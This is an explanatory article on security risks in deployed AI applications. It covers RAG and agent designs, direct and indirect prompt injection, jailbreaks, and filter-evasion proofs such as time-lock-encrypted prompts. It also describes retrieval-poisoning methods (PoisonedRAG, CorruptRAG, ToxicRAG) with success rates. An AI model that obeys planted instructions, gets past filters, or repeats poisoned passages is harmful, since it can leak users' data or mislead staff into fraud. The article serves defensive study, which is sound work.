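# Security Risks of Deployed AI Systems: Retrieval, Prompt Injection and Application Misuse

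## How a deployed AI application works and where attackers can reach it

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text until it can plausibly continue almost any text, which is enough to answer questions, summarise reports and write code. By itself, it only takes in text and produces more text. Companies build applications around models using ordinary software that looks up documents, passes text to the model, shows the result to a user and sometimes acts on it. People can attack such an application through the text it takes in, the documents it stores and the actions its owner allows it to take.

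Most of the subject concerns two designs, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and AI agents. In RAG, the application searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. An AI agent is a model with software that lets it choose and carry out actions outside itself, such as sending an email. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) covers RAG chatbots in *Guidelines on Technical Measures to Ensure the Security of AI* but leaves out agents because it considers them to be changing too fast for a stable list of threats and countermeasures.

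Security engineers classify damage by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies these categories to RAG. An attack on confidentiality extracts knowledge that the system should protect. An attack on integrity makes the system produce, retrieve or act on content the attacker chose. An attack on availability makes the system refuse legitimate questions or fail to answer them.

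A company might give its staff a chatbot for questions about internal procedures. An accounts clerk asks it what to check before changing a supplier's bank details. The correct answer, found in the finance manual, is to phone the supplier on a number already on file and then get a second signature. The question is routine, but a fraudster would benefit if the chatbot gave a different answer.

A real system built in much the same way runs at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. *chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions using more than 30,000 documents from the ATLAS experiment, a collaboration of about 6,000 people.

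### Filling the document store

Before anyone asks a question, software copies the company's files into a document store and splits each file into passages. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) gives their usual size as 100 to 1,000 tokens (a token is a fragment of a word, three or four characters in English). A smaller neural network, the embedding model, then converts each passage into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers (768 in chATLAS). Passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. In *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), 5,210 sections of companies' financial disclosures became 508,714 passages, more than anyone will proofread.

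Anyone who can edit an indexed folder can add text to the retrieval store. Outsiders can do so indirectly, because a supplier's PDF or an applicant's CV enters the store if an employee saves it in an indexed folder by mistake. At CERN, hundreds of people have contributed to an experiment's wiki over two decades, and the experiment's help forum also accepts replies by email.

The obvious danger is to integrity, because anyone who changes the finance manual also changes the answers the clerk receives. But confidentiality can suffer even if no attacker writes anything. If a manager saves the payroll in an indexed folder, the retrieval store then holds a second copy, and any colleague can query it unless the application applies the file's access rights to its passages.

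The vectors need as much care as the text. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a paper on small offline devices, points out that the vectors alone determine which passages are chosen. Computing them for 950 passages took a Raspberry Pi 5 about 29 minutes, so suppliers commonly ship ready-made vectors with the text. A company that accepts these vectors trusts the supplier to have computed them honestly.

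### Finding the passages

The clerk logs in and types the question. A guardrail, a filter that is often itself a model, checks the question. It then goes to the orchestrator, the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, calls tools and passes on the output. Some applications also rewrite the question. In chATLAS, a small model corrects the spelling and fills in references to earlier turns, so a follow-up such as "and for foreign ones?" becomes a complete query.

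Any user can enter text at this point, and so can anyone with a user's password. A hostile user mainly threatens confidentiality, by asking for documents or settings the chatbot should withhold, and availability, by sending requests that take a lot of computation. The attacker in the Japanese ministry's worked example of an internal chatbot is such a user.

The embedding model now turns the question into a vector **q**, and the application compares it with the vector **d**ᵢ of every passage. The common measure is cosine similarity, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use to score documents against a query. If qⱼ and dᵢⱼ stand for the j-th number in each vector, and m is how many numbers a vector holds, the score is:

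$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} q_j\,d_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m} q_j^{2}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_{ij}^{2}}}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The two square roots in the denominator are the lengths of the vectors, and dividing by them makes the score depend only on direction. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

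In a simplified example where each vector has only two numbers, the clerk's question is (0.8, 0.6). A passage from the finance manual at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A passage on supplier contracts at (1, 0) scores 0.8, and the canteen menu at (0, 1) scores 0.6. The application keeps the k highest-scoring passages, so if k is 2, it keeps the passages from the manual and on contracts.

Real systems keep more passages. *Beyond Similarity Search* uses a k of 8. By default, chATLAS takes the four closest passages from each of five sources and adds three per source from a keyword search, for up to 35 candidates. To merge the two rankings, it scores each passage by adding 1/(60 + rank) for every list the passage appears on, so a passage at the top of both lists scores twice as much as one at the top of one list and missing from the other.

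This calculation ignores who wrote a passage and whether it is true. A page focused on supplier bank details will tend to score well whoever wrote it, and it will reach the model if it scores higher than the k-th best honest passage. Applications can add filters. For example, chATLAS lets users choose sources and limit results by date. It also gives the model the longer parent text that each matching passage came from, so the model receives text that played no part in the match.

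### One input, several authors

The orchestrator then combines the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the user's question, in that order, into a single input. The system prompt contains standing instructions from whoever runs the application, and *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes it as fixed and invisible to the user. The template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same order and labels each passage with its source and page.

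The finance department, the supplier whose PDF somebody saved, the clerk and the company's own engineers have now all contributed to one stretch of text. Jurafsky and Martin express what the model does with it as a probability:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p\big(x_i \mid R(q);\ \text{instructions};\ q;\ x_{<i}\big)$$

Here q is the question, R(q) is the set of retrieved passages, x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the answer, and x₍<ᵢ₎ is the answer so far. Every token depends on both the passages and the instructions, which appear on the same side of the bar. Models have no separate channel for instructions, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) identifies this weakness as an underlying cause of many vulnerabilities in these applications.

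An attacker who gets a passage retrieved can try to steer the answer, which is an attack on integrity, or make the model refuse, which is an attack on availability. Confidentiality is also at risk, because anything the orchestrator puts into the input may appear in the answer, including the system prompt and parts of documents that the clerk was not authorized to see. The model's supplier can also influence every reply, and a tampered model could compromise integrity, availability or confidentiality.

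A final guardrail may check the answer before the clerk sees it. When the answer appears on a screen, the clerk can still doubt it, and links to the sources make it easier to check. But if another program inserts the answer into a web page or runs it as a command, it may do so before anyone has read it.

### Adding email and a calendar

Some months later the company connects the chatbot to staff mailboxes and calendars, which makes it an agent that works in a loop. The model outputs the name of a tool and the details the tool needs, the orchestrator runs the tool, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. The clerk can now ask the chatbot to summarize the day's messages from suppliers and book a call with one of them.

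Anyone who knows an employee's email address can now write text that the application may read. An outsider no longer needs an employee to save a file, because an email or a meeting invitation arrives without help. The possible harm has also grown. A wrong answer about bank details does nothing until the clerk acts on it, whereas an agent can itself forward a private thread (confidentiality), send a false confirmation in the clerk's name (integrity) or delete the week's meetings (availability). Often the attacker has not touched the model or anything the clerk typed. Xu and colleagues call this the central problem for RAG as a whole.

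### Six attacks and their names

The table gives the main attacks, each with one example from the company's chatbot.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Types text, as a user, to make the model disregard the application's instructions | An employee words a question so that the chatbot prints its hidden system prompt |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in a document, email or web page that the model reads while serving someone else | A stranger's email carries a line meant for the chatbot, telling it to forward the clerk's messages |
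| Jailbreaking | Words a request to get past restrictions on what the model may produce | An employee obtains malicious code by presenting the request as a security exercise |
| Training-data poisoning | Plants material in the data from which a developer trains a model | Someone seeds public websites with flawed code, and the model later recommends it to the company's programmers |
| Retrieval poisoning | Plants or alters documents so that the application retrieves them and gives the answer the attacker wants | Someone adds a page to the finance folder that drops the phone call to the supplier |
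| Denial of service | Sends input that uses up computing time, money or a usage allowance | A script submits huge requests until the chatbot hits its usage limit and stops for everyone |

The attacker is the user in direct prompt injection and a third party in indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues note that the user is often the victim of the indirect kind.

Jailbreaking overlaps with both, and writers use the terms loosely. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as something a user does, yet they also describe hidden instructions in documents that use the same techniques. The attacker's aim distinguishes the terms most clearly. A jailbreak is meant to bypass restrictions on what the model may produce, such as a refusal to write malware. An injection can divert the application from its task without breaking any of those restrictions. For example, it might make the application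 forward an email, which is harmful only because of who asked for it.

The term "data poisoning" is more confusing, because some authors use it for tampering with both training data and retrieved documents. The Japanese ministry reserves it for training data and mentions retrieved data in a footnote, while Vassilev and colleagues classify a poisoned document collection as indirect prompt injection. The distinction matters greatly for cleanup, because a company can delete a poisoned document and its vectors once someone finds it, but cannot remove poisoned training data from a model it has already shaped. A poisoned document also doesn't need to contain instructions. The false page in the finance folder only states a wrong procedure, and the chatbot repeats it, as it was designed to do with retrieved text.

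The ministry focuses on prompt injection and denial of service because an attacker can generally do both just by entering text. It treats training-data poisoning as less immediate, since the attacker must first get material into the training set.

### What changes once the application is live

In testing, colleagues ask sensible questions, but after launch strangers supply the questions and, later, the emails that the application processes. The chATLAS benchmark deliberately leaves out hostile input. That is reasonable for measuring whether a search finds the right page, but a good score is no evidence of how the system would handle an attacker.

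The documents also change after launch. chATLAS reloads its wiki and software documentation every week, so an inspection on launch day soon goes out of date. To keep out neglected material, the first load included only wiki pages modified in the previous five years, however old the pages were. Under a rule like that, a single edit is enough to make a forgotten page available to the chatbot again.

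Deployed applications accumulate permissions as they are extended. The company's chatbot began with access to the staff handbook, then gained the finance folder, the mailboxes and finally the ability to send email. Each request was sensible at the time, but together they put a stranger's email and confidential supplier records into the same input, with a tool that can send mail also available. Least privilege, the rule that a program or person should have only the access its task requires, is easy to follow at launch and harder after several useful extensions. chATLAS has also been extended since it went into continuous service in April 2024. It gained a link to the laboratory's chat platform in mid-2025 and now has a connector through which other AI agents could call it.

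The company usually cannot change the model. One organisation, the developer, trains the model, and another, the provider, builds it into an application for users. Vassilev and colleagues describe this split as common. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a provider can then modify them. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Both of the Japanese ministry's worked cases assume an external model. chATLAS also sends its questions to externally hosted models, though Egan and colleagues intend to move to models that CERN can run itself.

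The provider therefore has more of the protective work than the developer. The developer can train a model to resist improper instructions and to give the system prompt priority over other text. The provider writes that system prompt, chooses the documents, sets up the guardrails and decides what the orchestrator may access. The ministry lists six main kinds of protection against indirect prompt injection, and five are the provider's responsibility. A new version of the developer's model can also change how the chatbot treats a planted instruction, even if the provider has not changed any settings. The ministry lists a change of model as one of the times to review the protections around it.

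## Why language models confuse instructions with data

If a clerk asked a human assistant to read a stranger's email, and the email contained an order to forward the clerk's messages, the assistant would know that the order came from the stranger. A language model receives the order as a few dozen tokens in the same input as the system prompt and the clerk's request.

The orchestrator uses role markers to label each part of the model's input as the system prompt, the user's words or the output of a tool, and developers train models to rank instructions by these labels. But the labels are just more input. A model's only internal defense against an instruction inside an email is its training, which makes it less likely to follow the instruction.

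The learned ranking also depends partly on the wrong cues, such as writing style. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to detect from a model's internal state which role it was assigning to a piece of text. In four open models, text written in the style of a user still registered mostly as user text when it was labeled as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly.

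The markers still have some effect. Models have reserved tokens for them, and the provider's software determines whether a forged marker in an outside document becomes a reserved token or ordinary characters. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four model families and found that converting forgeries to ordinary characters cut attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of them, but by only 8 points in the fourth. An attacker who searched for substitute markers found them in three of the four families.

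Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that no amount of training can guarantee the separation. Part of their proof imagines an ideal observer who looks at the numbers inside the model for one piece of text and guesses whether the text came from a trusted source. If both origins are equally likely, the observer's error rate is:

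$$P_e^{*}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\text{TV})$$

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of the model's internal numbers for trusted and untrusted text differ, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.9, even the best observer is wrong 5% of the time at telling them apart. The distributions certainly overlap when a token first enters the model, because the word "phone" gets the same vector in the system prompt as in a stranger's email. Pant and colleagues assume that they also overlap in the later internal states, which combine each word with its context and determine what the model does. Their argument is therefore a good reason to distrust guarantees, but a model could still have a very low error rate. The argument also doesn't cover systems in which a program outside the model decides which tools may run.

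### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers have met this problem before with SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a supplier's name can make the database run it. This is called SQL injection, and Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming prompt injection after it.

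Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program first sends the database a command with a gap for the supplier's name, and the database works out the command's structure. The program then sends the name separately, and the database treats it only as a value to search for, whatever the visitor typed.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, the centre's technical director for platforms research, David C, concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. A database treats commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference. A language model has no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C regards training, labelling and detection as attempts to add the distinction to a technology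 that lacks it.

A system can keep instructions and data separate even when they share a channel. Ordinary computers hold programs and data in the same memory, which for decades let attackers insert data that the machine then ran as code, but processors can now mark regions of memory as not executable. Separation is harder for a language model because its job requires the data to affect the output. A database can store a supplier's name without understanding it, but a chatbot has to interpret an email to summarise it. Sometimes it should even follow instructions it finds in the data, such as those in a finance manual when a clerk asks it to set up a payment as the manual describes.

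### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* introduced the term in an account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

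The compiler had permission to write to that file, although the customer did not. It ran with both the customer's authority and its own, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use for a given write. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A customer would have to supply a capability for the output file, and no customer would have one for the billing records.

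The company's agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the clerk's permission to read and send mail, but the request comes from a stranger's email. The mail server receives a valid instruction from the clerk's account. Hardy could fix the compiler because each write had a definite purpose, which the programmer could tie to one source of authority. A model's decision to forward a thread depends on the whole input at once, which is why David C calls models "inherently confusable". David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the company's files, because the stranger has none.

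### Three conditions for data theft

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The company's agent gained all three as its permissions grew.

If the company limits the agent's access to private data by giving it a separate mailbox for general enquiries and no access to the finance folder, an attacker who plants an instruction has little to steal. The instruction can still make the agent send a false statement in the company's name. The enquiries are also private, and an instruction in one supplier's message might make the agent send out another supplier's message.

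Removing the untrusted content is difficult. Even if the company limited the agent to mail from colleagues, the agent would still see supplier messages that colleagues forward, and the finance folder already holds a supplier's PDF.

To stop data from leaving, the company must block more than email. Willison points out that a web request, an image loaded from an outside address or a link for the user to click can each carry data in its address. An invitation to an outside guest can also carry data out. Closing all these channels prevents the theft, but the stranger's text can still falsify the clerk's summary or delete the week's meetings, because Willison's conditions concern confidentiality, not integrity or availability. Product vendors have usually repaired such flaws by closing these channels, which leaves the model as easy to mislead as before.

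The company connected the mailbox so that the agent could read suppliers' messages, check them against internal records and reply, and each removal also takes away one of these functions.

### What the proofs about filters show

A company that wants to keep all three might add a guardrail that filters the model's inputs or outputs. The mathematical results on how well such filters can work prove something narrower than the claim writers sometimes cite them for, that filtering is hopeless.

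*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that judge text by its meaning. It begins with Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A filter therefore cannot reliably recognise every malicious program. However, the theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real computers.

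Their other proof applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can carry out any reversible rewriting a user describes, such as a cipher. It also assumes that the user may know how to reverse the rewriting and that a forbidden text stays forbidden when rewritten. Any harmless-looking answer could then be a rewritten forbidden text, so a consistent filter must allow everything or nothing.

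They also show that a filter can leak information even when it lets very little through. Suppose the company's chatbot has the payroll in its input and a filter that permits only the answers "yes" and "no". A clerk could ask for a manager's salary one binary digit at a time, and 16 answers would reveal any whole number up to 65,535. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access control, the ordinary security practice of deciding who may reach what. If the orchestrator doesn't give the model the payroll when the clerk is asking, the clerk can't extract the salary from the model's answers.

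The strict proof covers only filters that look at the output alone, not filters that compare the output with the input or inspect the model's internal state. It also concerns a user who wants the forbidden text and can decode it. That fits a dishonest employee better than a stranger whose email has to get past a filter and then mislead a model working for someone else.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, do address filters on the input. They prove that for some models no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. The filter must run much faster than the model, and it cannot look inside the model when it checks a prompt. The proof also assumes that innocent prompts are varied and that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working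 in parallel. The one they use is:

$$f(n,r)=r^{2^{t}} \bmod n$$

Here n is the product of two secret primes, r is a random number, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. A solver has to start with r and square it mod n t times, one step after another. With n = 33, r = 2 and t = 5, the steps give 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4. The maker knows that 33 is 3 × 11, so they can replace the exponent 2⁵ = 32 with its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, which is 12. Then 2¹² = 4,096, which also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. The shortcut saves no work at this size, but the solver's work grows in proportion to t, while the maker's barely grows.

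The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key. The result looks like random digits, which the attacker uses to make the random choices in an ordinary text generator, so the finished prompt reads like any other. The model in the proof recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out, but the filter has too little time to do the same.

Ball and colleagues concede that such a model may behave in a contrived way. The proof shows that such a model could exist, but no company would knowingly deploy it. With an ordinary chatbot, the attacker would also have to include directions for decoding the message, and a filter could look for those. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have mattered before, as when someone used one in 2016 to steal over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Their point about untrusted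 models is fair, since a tampered model could have the decoding built in.

There is also a theorem about output filters, which holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. It depends on a kind of harm that no efficient program can recognise, but much of the harm an agent could do in an accounts department is easier to recognise. For example, a few lines of code can check whether an email is going to an address on file.

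### How repeated attempts add up

None of these proofs gives a rate of failure, and a rate can mislead as well. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

$$1-(1-p)^{n}$$

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt. To keep the chance over 100 attempts down to 1%, the company would need to cut the success rate per attempt to about 1 in 10,000. Willison is therefore unimpressed by guardrails advertised as catching 95% of attacks. If such a guardrail were the only protection, an attacker would more likely than not get through within 14 independent attempts.

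Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same email again may fail if the model reliably ignores that wording. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, and a company that notices the failures can block the sender after the third. Readers can compare the formula with published tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, reported by The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*), VentureBeat and Schneier on Security (*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026).

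| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The measured figures are all lower than the prediction. One likely reason is that the average combines easy and hard cases. If attacks have a 2% success rate in half of all scenarios and never work in the other half, the average is 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in only about 43% of scenarios, compared with 63% if every scenario had a 1% rate. The setting matters even more. Attackers often misled Opus 4.6 when it operated a screen, but it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding task.

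### Making attacks rare or harmless

A company can tolerate a risk that it cannot eliminate. Pant and colleagues describe how engineers took roughly three decades to control attacks that smuggle code into memory, using several partial defences rather than a single cure. Models are also getting better at resisting attacks. Schneier on Security reports a benchmark in which attackers had a 5.5% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Opus 4.8, 2.0% against Opus 5 and 20% against the strongest GPT-5.6 model.

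If layers of defense fail independently, their failure rates multiply. When a filter misses 5% of attacks and the model behind it follows 1% of those it receives, 1 in 2,000 attacks succeeds, and an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. But Vassilev and colleagues warn that filters built on language models may fail on the same inputs as the models they protect, in which case the filter adds much less protection.

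An attack can be made harmless without relying on the model. The finance manual requires a phone call and a second signature because people can be fooled too. If the company keeps that rule, a misled chatbot can waste the clerk's time but cannot redirect a payment. More generally, David C recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and not using a language model for the job if the remaining risk is still intolerable. Vassilev and colleagues likewise suggest designing applications on the assumption that injection will sometimes succeed. They still consider testing worthwhile despite the theoretical limits, because it can make an attack require more resources than most attackers will commit.

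A low success rate is less reassuring to someone who has to protect many companies at once. An attacker who sends one message to each of 10,000 agents, with a 0.2% chance of success against each, can expect an average of 20 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent.

The company cannot work out from the design alone how often attacks will succeed against a particular model in a particular application, or how quickly that rate will rise once an attacker has studied the defence. It also cannot work out how often a filter and a model will fail on the same email, or how much useful work its agent would still do after losing one of Willison's three conditions.

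## Experiments on poisoning the documents an application retrieves

Researchers can measure retrieval poisoning without touching a live system by planting a text in a copy of a document store, asking a question and checking whether the application gives the answer they wanted. Most follow a test that Zou, Geng and colleagues introduced in *PoisonedRAG* (2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025. The planted text usually contains false statements and no hidden instructions.

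### The PoisonedRAG test

The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer. In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, the question is who runs OpenAI and the chosen answer is Tim Cook. A planted text P then has to meet two conditions:

$$P\in\mathcal{E}_k(Q;\,D\cup\Gamma)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{LLM}(Q;\{P\})=R$$

Q is the question, R the chosen answer, D the honest documents and Γ the set of all planted texts. $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the set of k passages in the combined store that score highest against the question. The first condition is that the application retrieves P. The second is that the model gives the chosen answer when P is the only passage it receives.

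In practice P arrives alongside honest passages, so meeting both conditions makes success likely but not certain. The test therefore scores the whole application over M questions:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{LLM}(Q_i;\,\mathcal{E}_k(Q_i;\,D\cup\Gamma))=R_i\big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the answer matches the attacker's choice and 0 when it does not. ASR is the attack success rate.

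A planted text can easily be retrieved without producing the attacker's chosen answer. Zou and colleagues tested texts that only repeated the question, using Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google queries, and a document store built from Wikipedia. The application retrieved these texts every time but gave the chosen answer to only 3% of questions. In their full attack, each text combines a part that resembles the question with a part, written by a language model, that supports the false answer.

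The attacker in this test knows the questions in advance and can add a few texts to the document store for each one, but cannot read the store or query the language model. In the "black-box" version, the attacker also knows nothing about the embedding model. In the "white-box" version, the attacker has the embedding model's parameters, which is plausible if a company uses a publicly available one.

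Suppose a fraudster plants five pages for the clerk's question about changing a supplier's bank details, each claiming that the company has dropped the phone call. With invented scores and k set to 5, the ranking might look like this:

| Rank | Passage | Score | Reaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted page A | 0.92 | Yes |
| 2 | Planted page B | 0.90 | Yes |
| 3 | Planted page C | 0.88 | Yes |
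| 4 | Finance manual: phone the supplier | 0.86 | Yes |
| 5 | Planted page D | 0.85 | Yes |
| 6 | Finance manual: get a second signature | 0.82 | No |
| 7 | Planted page E | 0.80 | No |
| 8 | Supplier contracts | 0.78 | No |
| 9 | Last year's fraud warning | 0.75 | No |
| 10 | Payment calendar | 0.71 | No |

Before the attack, the model would have received all five genuine passages. Now it receives four planted pages and one genuine passage. The rule about the second signature is no longer included, although its score has not changed. If the fraudster had planted only page A, the model would still have received four genuine passages.

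Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts to make a model give false answers. With Google's PaLM 2 answering, the black-box attack, which requires no access to the embedding model, succeeded on 97% of the NQ questions, 99% on HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several articles) and 91% on MS-MARCO (Bing queries). Knowing the embedding model hardly helped. A chatbot with 21 million Wikipedia passages gave the false answer 94% to 100% of the time under the black-box attack. The size of the store offers little protection because a planted text only has to outrank the passages on its own subject.

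Ordinary misinformation on the right subject can succeed even without the part that resembles the question. The false passages alone succeeded on 57% of MS-MARCO questions, 69% on NQ and 100% on HotpotQA.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) got lower figures in a later replication, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which tested 13 attacks and 7 defences on 15 datasets, collectively called RSB. Using the original code, they measured a 62% success rate on NQ. The application still retrieved nearly all the planted texts, but those texts were less convincing because a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, had written them. When GPT-4.1 wrote them, success against the same chatbot rose to 84%. The published rates therefore depend partly on how well the attacker's model writes, and an attacker can buy a better one. Zhang, Xin and colleagues estimated that attacking the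 NQ questions would cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini and $96 with GPT-4.1.

### Attacks with a single document

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question, because five pages making the same false claim might catch an administrator's attention and some attackers get only one chance to add anything. Its attack, CorruptRAG, describes the correct answer as outdated and presents the false one as current.

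*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) expands this into a short story. The document describes the old answer as once correct, followed by made-up events that overturned it and a list of institutions that supposedly agree. Across three datasets and four small models, ToxicRAG succeeded 61% to 91% of the time. The better version of CorruptRAG succeeded 55% to 77% of the time, and PoisonedRAG, limited to one text, 22% to 46%.

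Ranking first more often did not make an attack more successful. On NQ, a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and 47% under ToxicRAG, but with Llama 3 8B the attacks' success rates were 32% and 88%, respectively. Lu and colleagues do not claim to know why. One plausible reason is that ToxicRAG's story makes the passages with the correct answer look outdated.

These figures come from very small stores. For NQ, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 planted documents, so these made up almost half the store. MS-MARCO had 9,139 genuine passages, and ToxicRAG's success rate there fell to between 61% and 63%. In a separate test on HotpotQA with up to 100,000 genuine passages, its success rate varied less than CorruptRAG's. Each result comes from a single run on 100 questions, and different attacks may have been tested on different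 questions. ToxicRAG never led the next-best attack by more than 11 points, a gap that chance could produce in samples of that size.

The story format would suit a company's document store well because genuine policy updates also say that a procedure has changed, give a reason and name the committee that approved it.

### What makes a store easier to poison

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested every combination of seven design choices, 432 in all. They then used a linear regression to estimate how much each choice changed the attack success rate. The largest effects were:

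| Change to the application | Effect on attack success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Using the model gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +17 |
| Following links between related documents instead of searching by keyword | −14 |
| Searching by vector instead of by keyword | −7 |
| Poisoning two document stores instead of one | +6 |
| Using two document stores instead of one | −4 |

The experiment used 100 pairs of similar questions in total, drawn from MS-MARCO and HotpotQA. The length of the passages and the overlap between them made almost no difference. gpt-oss-120b declined fewer questions than Llama 4 Scout, and many of the extra answers it gave were the attacker's. There were some large differences behind the averages, as following links worked well on MS-MARCO and much less well on HotpotQA.

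Pereira and colleagues found that retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance that a planted passage reached the model by 9 percentage points. Zou and colleagues had found that attack success instead fell once the application retrieved more passages than had been planted. The results differ because Zou and colleagues' five planted texts already filled the top places, so any further passages were genuine. Pereira and colleagues generated only one false passage per question, and retrieving five passages could pick it up even when it ranked fourth.

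Adding correct passages to the store also helps. Zhang, Xin and colleagues generated extra ones for each target question. With five extra passages, PoisonedRAG's success rate on NQ fell from 62% to 11%, and with 30 it fell to 3%. The success rate of the stronger version of CorruptRAG fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%. But each added passage began with the target question, which gave it the same ranking advantage as a planted text. Pages in a finance manual rarely begin with a question, but entries in a list of frequently asked questions do, so a company might get some of this benefit by writing such a list for the procedures a fraudster would most want to change.

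The choice of model matters less for false statements than for planted instructions. RSB compared ten models from 2024 and 2025. When the retrieved documents contained planted instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the attacker's answer 65% of the time, while most of the other models did so more than 90% of the time. When they contained PoisonedRAG's false statements, it did so 56% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o at 54%. None of the studies in this section ran a poisoning attack on a leading model of late 2026, so their rates may not hold for current products.

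*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains why text that resembles the question is so effective at getting other material retrieved. The researchers tested 225 combinations of three medical collections, three embedding models, five question sets and five kinds of planted content. Some of the content, such as an invented patient's personal details, had nothing to do with the question. They attached the content to the question and counted a success if the result ranked in the top two.

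Let f(q) be the vector of the question and f(q ⊕ p) the vector of the question with content p attached. Xian and colleagues found that unrelated content shifts the vector roughly at right angles to f(q). If **v** is that shift, then:

$$f(q\oplus p)\approx f(q)+\mathbf{v},\quad f(q)\cdot\mathbf{v}\approx 0\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f(q)\cdot f(q\oplus p)\approx \lVert f(q)\rVert^2$$

When similarity is measured by dot product, the planted document therefore scores about as well as a copy of the question would. Its cosine similarity is slightly lower because the vector is longer. If f(q) has length 1 and **v** has length 0.5, the cosine is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. Legitimate passages are often much further from the question, so they rank below the planted document.

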